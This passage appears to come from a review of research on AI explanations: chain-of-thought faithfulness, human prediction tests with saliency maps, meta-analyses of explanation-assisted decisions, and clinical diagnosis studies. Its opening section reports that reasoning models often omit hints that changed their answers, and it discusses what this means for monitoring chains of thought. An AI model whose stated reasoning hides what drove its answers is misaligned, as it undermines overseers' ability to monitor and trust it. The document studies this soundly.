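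In 2025, Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues). The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most cases, then, a reader of the chain of thought would not have learned what had changed the answer.

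Both models are well over a year old, and these rates should not be applied to newer ones without a new test. The rates also depend on the hint and on what researchers count as mentioning it. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, but that study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. *Lie to Me* also cites work that found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without a planted hint.

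*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in reasoning models with public weights, the reasoning text and the answer that follows it differ in how faithful they are. This matters because many products show users only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning. An average faithfulness rate also does little to help someone reading one particular chain of thought. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a new benchmark, FaithCoT-Bench, that tests whether researchers can judge faithfulness case by case.

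The hint tests may understate how useful a chain of thought can be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that such text can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful by this standard. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. But if a task is too hard to do without written working, the text has to contain at least some of the steps that lead to the answer, and someone monitoring the model can check them. The text may still leave out other influences on the answer.

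## Do explanations help people understand the model?

People may learn nothing from an explanation, even if it accurately reflects the model. To test whether they have learned anything, researchers often use forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output. This measures what people can do, so an explanation can't score well just because they liked it. Someone who predicts that a classifier will call a husky in the snow a wolf has understood something about the classifier, even though the classifier is wrong.

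### Designing a fair test

A badly designed forward simulation test can give a high score to an explanation that taught people nothing. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe several ways this can happen. If people see the explanation for the same case they have to predict, it may reveal the model's output. For example, a LIME explanation often comes with the model's predicted probability. If the model is usually right, people can do well by working out the correct answer and ignoring the model. They may also learn a lot from examples of the model's outputs, with or without explanations.

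Hase and Bansal showed people explanations for one set of cases and tested them on another. They chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, and they measured how well people predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations. They also ran a counterfactual version of the test, in which people saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered input. A refused loan applicant similarly wants to know how changing the application would affect the decision.

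Even a good prediction test measures only part of understanding. Speith and colleagues say that understanding involves several abilities, including predicting and explaining. People may predict well by using a shortcut without knowing the model's rule, or they may know the rule but apply it badly. Scores can also depend on memory. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 examples but couldn't look back at them during the forward test, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

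### Early experiments with real tools

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the first model's outputs and 71% of the second's. LIME raised accuracy on the income model by about 11 percentage points. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on the counterfactual test, in which participants predicted the model's output for an altered input. Those explanations came from a model designed to classify by such comparisons, so LIME was the only post-hoc tool with a clear benefit.

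Neither result is very strong. The paper's two main tables contain 20 overlapping comparisons, and at a 5% significance threshold, chance would produce about one positive result. The estimates were also imprecise, so some of the other explanations may have helped too. Everyone took the test first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for part of any gain.

One film review shows how explanations can fail to help people predict a model's output. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its rating after "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The rating changed to negative, but only 7 of 13 responses predicted this. One method had given "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for the positive rating, which didn't show what would happen without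 that word. LIME gave the three replaced words weights too small to suggest that the rating would change.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment, with 1,150 online participants. Each participant saw either no explanations or one kind of heat map, which avoided the practice problem. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps, and repeated this twice more. The researchers used three tasks and compared six methods for making the maps.

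- The first task used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by their background. In the last round, people who had studied maps from GradCAM predicted 84% of its outputs, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps.
- For a classifier that identified two plant families from their leaves, three methods clearly helped. The best of them, plain gradients, had been one of the least helpful for wolves and huskies.
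- For a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the methods helped.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because highlighting an ear doesn't show which property of the ear mattered, and the two foxes' ears look much alike. They used a program to measure how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the areas were more alike.

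They also checked whether methods that scored as more faithful on a deletion test were more helpful. They found no clear link, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least helpful in the two tasks where maps worked.

The study is sometimes cited as evidence that a wrong explanation is worse than none, including in *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps. The claim is based on a control group that saw heat maps made without using the classifier. But that group's overall score was only 5% to 6% below the score without explanations in two of the tasks, and 2% above it in the leaf task. This suggests that uninformative maps were useless, but it's weak evidence that they did harm. The review has stronger evidence for its conclusion that other kinds of explanation usually worked better than saliency maps.

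Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also compared scores for heat maps with human performance. They asked 320 members of the public to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a heat map or three similar training images. The correlations between the maps' scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so the scores barely predicted which maps would help.

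But these scores measured how well a map overlapped with a box that someone had drawn around the object, not how faithful it was to the classifier. A map that correctly showed a classifier relying on snow would have scored badly. People were also judging whether the label was right, which they could often do by looking at the photograph. For everyday objects, their average accuracy was 72.4% without an explanation, 72.6% with GradCAM, and 72.1% with a map that highlighted the main object without using the classifier. The similar training images raised accuracy to 76.1% for everyday objects but lowered it from 61.7% to 57.2% for dog breeds.

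Kares and colleagues compared three saliency map methods using people's ratings, tests of their performance, and functional scores. According to Baer and colleagues, the three measures disagreed about which method was best. A developer who chose a method because users liked it could therefore miss one that helped them more.

These experiments couldn't establish whether faithfulness itself matters, because the maps they compared also differed in other ways. One method may produce scattered dots and another a smooth patch, and people may find the patch easier to use even if the dots are more faithful. The differences in faithfulness were also often small. All three studies that compared methods used photographs, so people could draw on what they already knew about animals and objects. Other researchers have deliberately given people wrong explanations, but Baer and colleagues point out that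 those experiments measured how well people did a task with the AI's help, not how well they understood the AI.

### Changing only the accuracy of the explanation

Baer and colleagues tested explanations that differed only in accuracy. They showed 200 university graduates wavy lines that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into Class A or Class B. Each line was 200 points long and rose and fell at random. The researchers had added a peak to each Class A line and a valley to each Class B line, both 30 points wide and randomly positioned. Other peaks and valleys of about the same size made the added one hard to spot.

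A heat map over each line highlighted the part the AI had supposedly used. It didn't show whether that part was a peak or a valley, so people still had to work out the rule. To make the maps less accurate, the researchers changed only the position of the highlighted area, moving it sideways until just 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true location.

Each participant saw only one level of accuracy. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines, learning the correct answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heat maps were visible in both rounds. Guessing would give an average score of 50%.

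| Overlap with the true location | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People with fully correct maps did significantly better than those whose maps were 70% or 55% correct. People with 85% correct maps scored an estimated 6.6 points lower than those with fully correct maps, but this comparison was inconclusive because the data were compatible with a difference from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. People with 70% correct maps scored 8.1 points lower than those with 85% correct maps, a significant difference.

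Accuracy barely changed between the 70% and 55% maps, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a possible threshold, below which making an explanation worse does no further damage. But people with 70% maps were already within five points of guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. An easier task might have shown a steady decline.

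Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than chance. With maps that were only 70% or 55% accurate, nobody predicted more than 15. Less accurate maps therefore reduced the number of people who did well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

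Even those who did well often couldn't state the rule. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct maps, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, such as the general trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. The nine may have learned to respond to the right shapes without being able to describe them, or they may have found a shortcut. Either way, anyone who relied on their account of the AI would have been misinformed. Across the whole study, 23 people (not the same group) described only the highlighting, not the line beneath it, which suggests some of them didn't know how to use a heat map.

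The study is a limited guide to real tools because it used one artificial task, with a simple rule and no real AI model. Every participant saw a heat map, so the results can't show how well people would have done without one, or whether the 70% maps misled people or failed to help. Deletion scores measure faithfulness differently, so they can't be compared with the study's percentages.

### Feeling that one understands

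Many people in Baer and colleagues' study thought they understood the AI when they couldn't predict its answers. Among those shown fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. So did 40% of those shown maps that were 70% correct and 37% of those shown maps that were 55% correct, although both groups predicted the AI's answers little better than chance.

When the maps were fully correct, people's ratings of the explanations correlated somewhat with prediction accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). At lower levels of correctness, most of these correlations were close to zero. This is a problem for evaluating tools by asking users, because the ratings were most informative for explanations already known to be correct. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they rated more highly. Combining several kinds of explanation earned some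 of the highest ratings in their study but did not clearly improve prediction.

People's confidence in their reading of an explanation can be just as misleading. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

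This may be partly because people respond to being given a reason, regardless of its content. Researchers test this with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no information about why the model produced its output. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a small 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of a prototype nutrition advice app. Placebo explanations increased people's trust and their sense of understanding about as much as real ones did.

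Shymanski and colleagues ran their own experiment with chess puzzles. When participants made a mistake in practice, an assistant recommended a better move. One group got no explanation, and another got placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation already implied. A third got useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help, and the researchers scored them on speed and number of moves.

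The placebo group had the highest average score in practice (0.130) and the lowest in the test (0.102). The group with useful explanations averaged 0.129 in the test, significantly more than the placebo group but not significantly more than the group with no explanations, which averaged 0.110. The three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how well they thought the assistant explained its moves, so a survey alone would not have shown that useful explanations led to better test scores than placebo ones.

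The paper's abstract goes further and claims that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality. The results don't support this, because people given placebo explanations were no more satisfied than people given none. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts, mostly because people had not finished or had made too many mistakes, and this may have affected the comparison. Since people wrote the explanations and the test measured chess skill, the experiment is better evidence about teaching than about understanding an AI model.

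### Drawing wrong conclusions from correct explanations

People can also misunderstand an entirely correct explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of models that predicted someone's risk of disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to be sure that every explanation was faithful. Participants judged whether statements about the model were true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation.

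One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. Participants might have to judge whether higher BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The correct answer was that they couldn't tell from the chart, because a long bar shows that a measurement matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. A loan applicant given a list of "most important factors" could also wrongly assume that it shows whether each factor helped or hurt.

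| Explanation | Correct answers about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Chart of how two measurements affect the prediction | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as an equation or decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that went beyond the explanation. Counterfactual explanations gave the best result, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer. Guessing at random among the three options would be right a third of the time. People who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

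Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that explanations people find easy to read are also more likely to mislead them. People overinterpreted both charts more often than counterfactuals, which were harder to read. But the equation and decision tree were also harder to read than the charts, and people were not significantly better at recognising their limits. Some participants may also have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer" for any explanation. The study still shows that faithfulness doesn't prevent misunderstanding, since every explanation in it was faithful.

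### When a more faithful explanation is worth having

Baer and colleagues' results suggest that making an explanation tool more faithful could help users much more in some cases than in others. In their task, raising the overlap from 70% to 85% led to about 1.6 more correct predictions out of 20, whereas raising it from 55% to 70% led to only about 0.4 more. Nobody knows where current tools would fall on this scale, so developers can't use these figures to predict how much an improvement would help users.

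To show that making an explanation more faithful helped people, a developer would have to test people using the old and new versions, which should differ only in faithfulness. People with the new version should predict the model's outputs on new cases better than people with the old one, by a margin the developer decided in advance would justify the change. They should also do better than people who saw the same outputs without explanations, because otherwise the change may only have made a harmful explanation harmless. If they will have to explain the model's decisions to others, they should also be able to say what the model relied on.

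The test should include cases in which the model is wrong. Baer and colleagues' simulated AI never made a mistake, so an explanation that was accurate about the AI was also accurate about the lines. With the wolf classifier, a faithful explanation would highlight the snow, while a less faithful one might highlight the animal and look more sensible. If the test used only photographs of wolves in snow and huskies on grass, people would make the same predictions with either explanation, so the results wouldn't show which one had taught them more about the classifier.

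A more faithful explanation can also be worth having even if it doesn't help anyone predict the model better. A loan refusal notice, for example, has to give the lender's real reasons.

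## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Someone who gets advice from an AI system must decide each time whether to follow it. A good explanation should make that easier by showing when the advice rests on bad reasons. Researchers can test this by counting how many decisions people get right, but the result depends heavily on what they compare the explained advice with.

Suppose loan officers judge 60% of applications correctly on their own, 70% when they see a model's answer, and 71% when they also see an explanation. A company selling the explanation tool could truthfully say that it improved officers' accuracy by 11 points, even though ten of those points came from seeing the model's answer. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers need a prediction-only baseline, in which people see the AI's answer without an explanation. If the model alone would judge 75% of applications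 correctly, the bank would get more decisions right by using it without the officers.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks, researchers first convert each result to a common scale:

effect size = (average score with explanations − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 is a gain of 6 points and an effect size of 0.1 is a gain of about 1 point.

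*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27. Both looked at tasks in which people sort cases into categories, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and both made the two comparisons separately.

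In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked more broadly whether people and AI together do better than either alone. They used 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, only some of which included explanations.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Data | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations, against people alone | 5,083 participants | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
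| Haag | AI with explanations, against people alone | 4,589 participants | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations, against prediction only | 999 observations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | AI with explanations, against prediction only | 7,706 participants | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, against people alone | 106 experiments | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
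| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, against the better of the two alone | 106 experiments | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

People clearly make better decisions with an AI that explains its answers than with no AI, but nearly all of that benefit comes from the answers. Schemmer and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from the explanations themselves, but with only 11 comparisons they could not rule out a benefit large enough to be useful. They estimated that the true effect in another experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Haag had far more data and found a statistically significant but very small benefit.

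Even that small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist from medical research. Common problems included giving too little information about how people were assigned to groups and dropping participants after the experiment started. In the prediction-only comparison, the effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. The 0.05 was not significant. Haag reports the 0.11 as significant, although the interval given (−0.04 to 0.25) includes zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

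Haag also reused some data from the earlier meta-analysis, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as a kind of explanation, while Haag's prediction-only groups included some people who saw a confidence score. If such scores help people, Schemmer's choice would make explanations look better and Haag's would make them look worse. Both estimates were still close to zero.

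Haag found that a few unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies in the prediction-only comparison, and leaving them out barely changed the average. This suggests that the near-zero average doesn't come from large benefits in some tasks cancelling out harm in others. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these estimates were too imprecise to rank the three types.

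Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This is weaker evidence about explanations than the prediction-only comparisons, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. More importantly, they found that people with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. An organisation that is free to choose may therefore gain more by deciding whether a person or the AI should do the task than by explaining the AI's answers.

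The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI correctly classified 73% of hotel reviews as real or fake, people alone scored 55%, and people with the AI scored 69%. On bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Explanations are supposed to help with that judgement, and people who are bad at the task need that help more.

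### Explanations with feedback

People might need practice with feedback before they can use explanations well. A loan officer could discover that the model is usually wrong when its explanation includes a certain reason, but only by learning how each loan turned out.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that most experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis had not given people a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

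They then compared the results with and without feedback. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, they measured how well people and AI did together against the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, the effect was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate was based on only 24 effect sizes. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

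Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve joint performance only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. Their data can't establish this, because none of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. The pattern remained when the analysis adjusted for several such differences one at a time, but the tasks may have differed in ways nobody recorded. The result is a good reason to run an experiment that assigns feedback at random. It also means the meta-analyses mostly describe people who had little chance to learn from the explanations they used.

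### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three experiments that separated the AI's answer from its explanation. In the first, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by working out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choosing the missing one. They answered each puzzle three times, first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map.

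| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and seeing the explanation didn't improve their accuracy further. The explanation did make them slightly more confident, which the answer alone had not. The study may have underestimated how much explanations help, however, because people had already committed to an answer twice before seeing one.

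The second experiment avoided this problem by giving different kinds of help to different people, 20 in each group. In every group with AI advice, the AI was right on six of ten puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the groups with AI advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. There was no significant difference between people who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option. People with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those shown probabilities, but this difference fell just short of significance. The groups also saw different sets of puzzles, and the answers came from two different models, so small differences between groups mean little.

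Cohen and colleagues also calculated the effect of using the AI's answer whenever its top option was more than ten percentage points above the next one, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5% among the people who saw probabilities. Nobody has tried it on new participants, but it would need no explanation.

The third experiment gave a very different result. Eighty students, again 20 per group, answered ten logic questions from the US law-school admission test with advice from ChatGPT-5, which answered six correctly.

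| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation based on an expert guide | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's own explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points over the prediction-only baseline and made them more accurate than the AI alone, which was 60% accurate. People who saw the explanations agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, so they weren't just trusting it more. Explanations should have this effect, and this is their best result among the experiments in this section.

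It rests on very little data, though. The AI was wrong on only four questions, so each group of 20 people had 80 chances to correct it. People with its explanations did so 38 times and people without any explanation 22 times. A different four questions might have produced a different gap, and groups of 20 are small for any comparison. The paper also reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes. Two different measures would hardly ever give identical values, so at least one is probably a copying error. The percentages are consistent, since 89.2% of the six questions the AI got right plus 47.5% of the four it got wrong comes to 7.25 correct answers out of ten, which matches the reported 72.5%.

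The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to discuss every answer choice in a sentence or two, so participants received short arguments about the question itself. These could help them solve it even if they had nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. The experiment may therefore show the value of those arguments rather than the value of explaining a model. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right answer, but the result is not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

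### Following good and bad advice more often

In two larger experiments, people who saw explanations written by language models mostly responded by agreeing with the AI more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 online participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a threshold. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

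None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, led to less agreement than the neutral ones, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. They also slowed people down.

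Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, but this combination of explanations and feedback, which Berger and colleagues recommend, didn't help them. This counts against the idea that feedback is enough to make explanations useful, although 6 practice cases and 20 scored ones may be too few to learn from. There may also have been little to learn, because GPT-4o gave its prediction first and then wrote an argument for it, and such arguments may sound much the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

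In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. They saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half the participants also saw a written explanation, which raised accuracy by about three percentage points compared with those who saw none. This result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

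The gain did not come from catching mistakes. People with explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people without them, but rejected wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% against 40.0%, a difference too small to be reliable). In a task with only two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r,

where p is how often the AI is right, a is how often the person follows it when it is right, and r is how often the person rejects it when it is wrong. Without explanations this gives 0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0 = 62.4%, and with them 0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7 = 65.4%. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often was enough to raise accuracy. Simply accepting its verdict every time would have given 75%.

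A second part of the experiment shows how this could go wrong with a worse AI. Half the participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. They followed correct advice 4.9 points more often, but rejected wrong advice 6.1 points less often. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, this raises accuracy by about 2 points. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, their accuracy would fall by about half a point.

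The separate verdicts changed people's behaviour only when they agreed with each other. People then rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time whether its two verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. People who saw the verdicts conflict rejected the AI's advice no more often than people who couldn't see the conflict.

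### Whether explanations make answers easier to check

One proposed account of these mixed results is that people follow bad advice partly because checking it takes effort. An explanation would then reduce overreliance if it made checking easier. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites earlier papers for two parts of this account: Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' claim that people verify an answer only when the effort is low enough.

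If an AI reports that 8,633 is not a prime number, the explanation "89 × 97" lets anyone check the answer with one multiplication, while a heat map over the digits would be useless. For most decisions, no explanation makes the answer this easy to check. A loan officer, for example, can't confirm today that an applicant will default next year, whatever explanation the AI gives.

The account can be put roughly as a rule that people check an answer when

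q · L > c,

where q is the chance they think the AI is wrong, L is what a mistake would cost them and c is the effort of checking. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a mistake that would cost them 10, checking is worth 3 to them, and they won't do it if it costs 4. An explanation that cuts the effort to 2 should persuade them to check. But a convincing explanation may also reduce the chance they assign to a mistake. If that falls to 10%, checking is worth only 1, and they will accept the answer even though it has become easier to check.

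Several results fit the idea that explanations help when they make an AI's answer easier to check. Explanations helped most in the experiment with logic questions, where people could compare a short argument with the question on the same screen. They added nothing in the visual puzzles, where people had to translate sentences about shapes back into a picture. Mishra and colleagues think their explanations failed to help people catch errors because the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict without adding evidence about the car. Ease of checking could also explain why, in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, similar training images helped people judge labels for everyday objects but not for dog breeds. Most people can easily see whether two pictures both show a teapot, but not whether two dogs are the same breed. However, these are interpretations after the fact, and none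 of these experiments measured the effort of checking or changed it while keeping everything else the same.

Other results fit this account less well. The explanations based on an expert guide were as brief as ChatGPT-5's and covered the same logic questions, so they should have been about as easy to check, but accuracy with them was 17 points lower. And if people can't check a prediction about a student's grade from a table of facts, an explanation can't change what they do by making checking easier. Marusich and colleagues nevertheless found that people followed the AI more often with explanations. That makes more sense if the explanations made the AI seem less likely to be wrong.

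Lim and colleagues' own experiment tested more directly how well people check an AI's reasoning. They had GPT-5 present its reasoning for arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, from a bare answer to a plan followed by its steps or a series of smaller problems. They then planted a single error in some of the texts and asked 50 people to find it. People were better at finding errors in a plain step-by-step chain of thought, though they preferred formats that divided the solution into labelled parts. With those formats, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check.

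## Do explanations help clinicians diagnose?

Doctors may use explanations better than the students and online workers in most experiments, because they can compare an explanation with what they know about the disease. If a model reports white lines in a mole, a dermatologist can look for them. Experiments with doctors are also relevant to whether medicine should rely on measured performance, because an explanation that adds nothing to the AI's answer is a poor substitute for testing the AI.

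### Two studies of melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs of skin. Fourteen dermatologists marked the features that supported the known diagnosis in 3,611 images, and the researchers trained a network to detect these features. The system diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two suspicious features, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. Its written explanation listed the features behind the diagnosis, so the system is more like an inherently interpretable model than one explained with LIME or SHAP. Outlines based on a GradCAM heat map showed roughly where each feature was.

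In the experiment, 116 clinicians each diagnosed 15 images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and moles they identified correctly, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. It was 73.2% with the explanation, but this further gain was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

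The explanations had a larger effect on clinicians' confidence and trust. Compared with seeing the AI's diagnosis alone, seeing an explanation as well raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's by 18%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this increase could easily have been due to chance. The explanations stated whether the evidence for each feature was strong or weak, but clinicians trusted uncertain predictions as much as confident ones (6.96 and 6.95 out of 10).

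A later study by some of the same researchers did find a significant benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they used an improved version of the system. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation (P = 0.013).

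| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
| Images per person | 15 | 16 |
| Round without AI | Yes | No |
| Explanation shown | All detected features, including uncertain ones | Only the most confident |
| Other tasks with each image | Rating confidence and trust | None |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 81% | 86.5% |
| Clinicians with the AI's diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
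| Clinicians with diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |

Chanda and colleagues suggest that explanations helped more in 2025 because participants had fewer other tasks, the AI was more accurate and the explanations were shorter. These suggestions are reasonable, but neither study tested them separately. The results also may not conflict. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the reported P values suggests that chance alone could produce a difference that large. Even the larger gain amounts to less than half an extra correctly diagnosed image per dermatologist.

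The order of the rounds is a more serious problem. In both studies, everyone saw the explanations last, for images they had already diagnosed. Practice could therefore account for some of the gain, as it could in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The 2025 paper cites evidence that doctors rarely remember images they have seen before, but that evidence comes from radiology, and people could get better at the task without remembering individual images. Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice.

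In one part of the 2025 study, which tracked 51 dermatologists by webcam, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, a statistically significant gain. In the other, which tracked 25 dermatologists on site with a more precise device, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. That gain was not significant, though a test of so few people could easily miss a real effect. The eye movements don't show that explanations made the work easier. Dermatologists fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed (19.6 against 14.2 without explanations, and 22.7 against 16.7 with them). The higher counts with explanations could mean that dermatologists had to think harder, or that there was more on the screen to look at.

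In both studies, clinicians with the AI's help scored lower on their cases than the AI scored on the test images from which the researchers drew those cases. An explanation that helped clinicians recognise when the AI was right could therefore have improved their accuracy considerably.

### Brain scans

*Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation on the glioma grading task* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 neurosurgeons on grading brain tumours from scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

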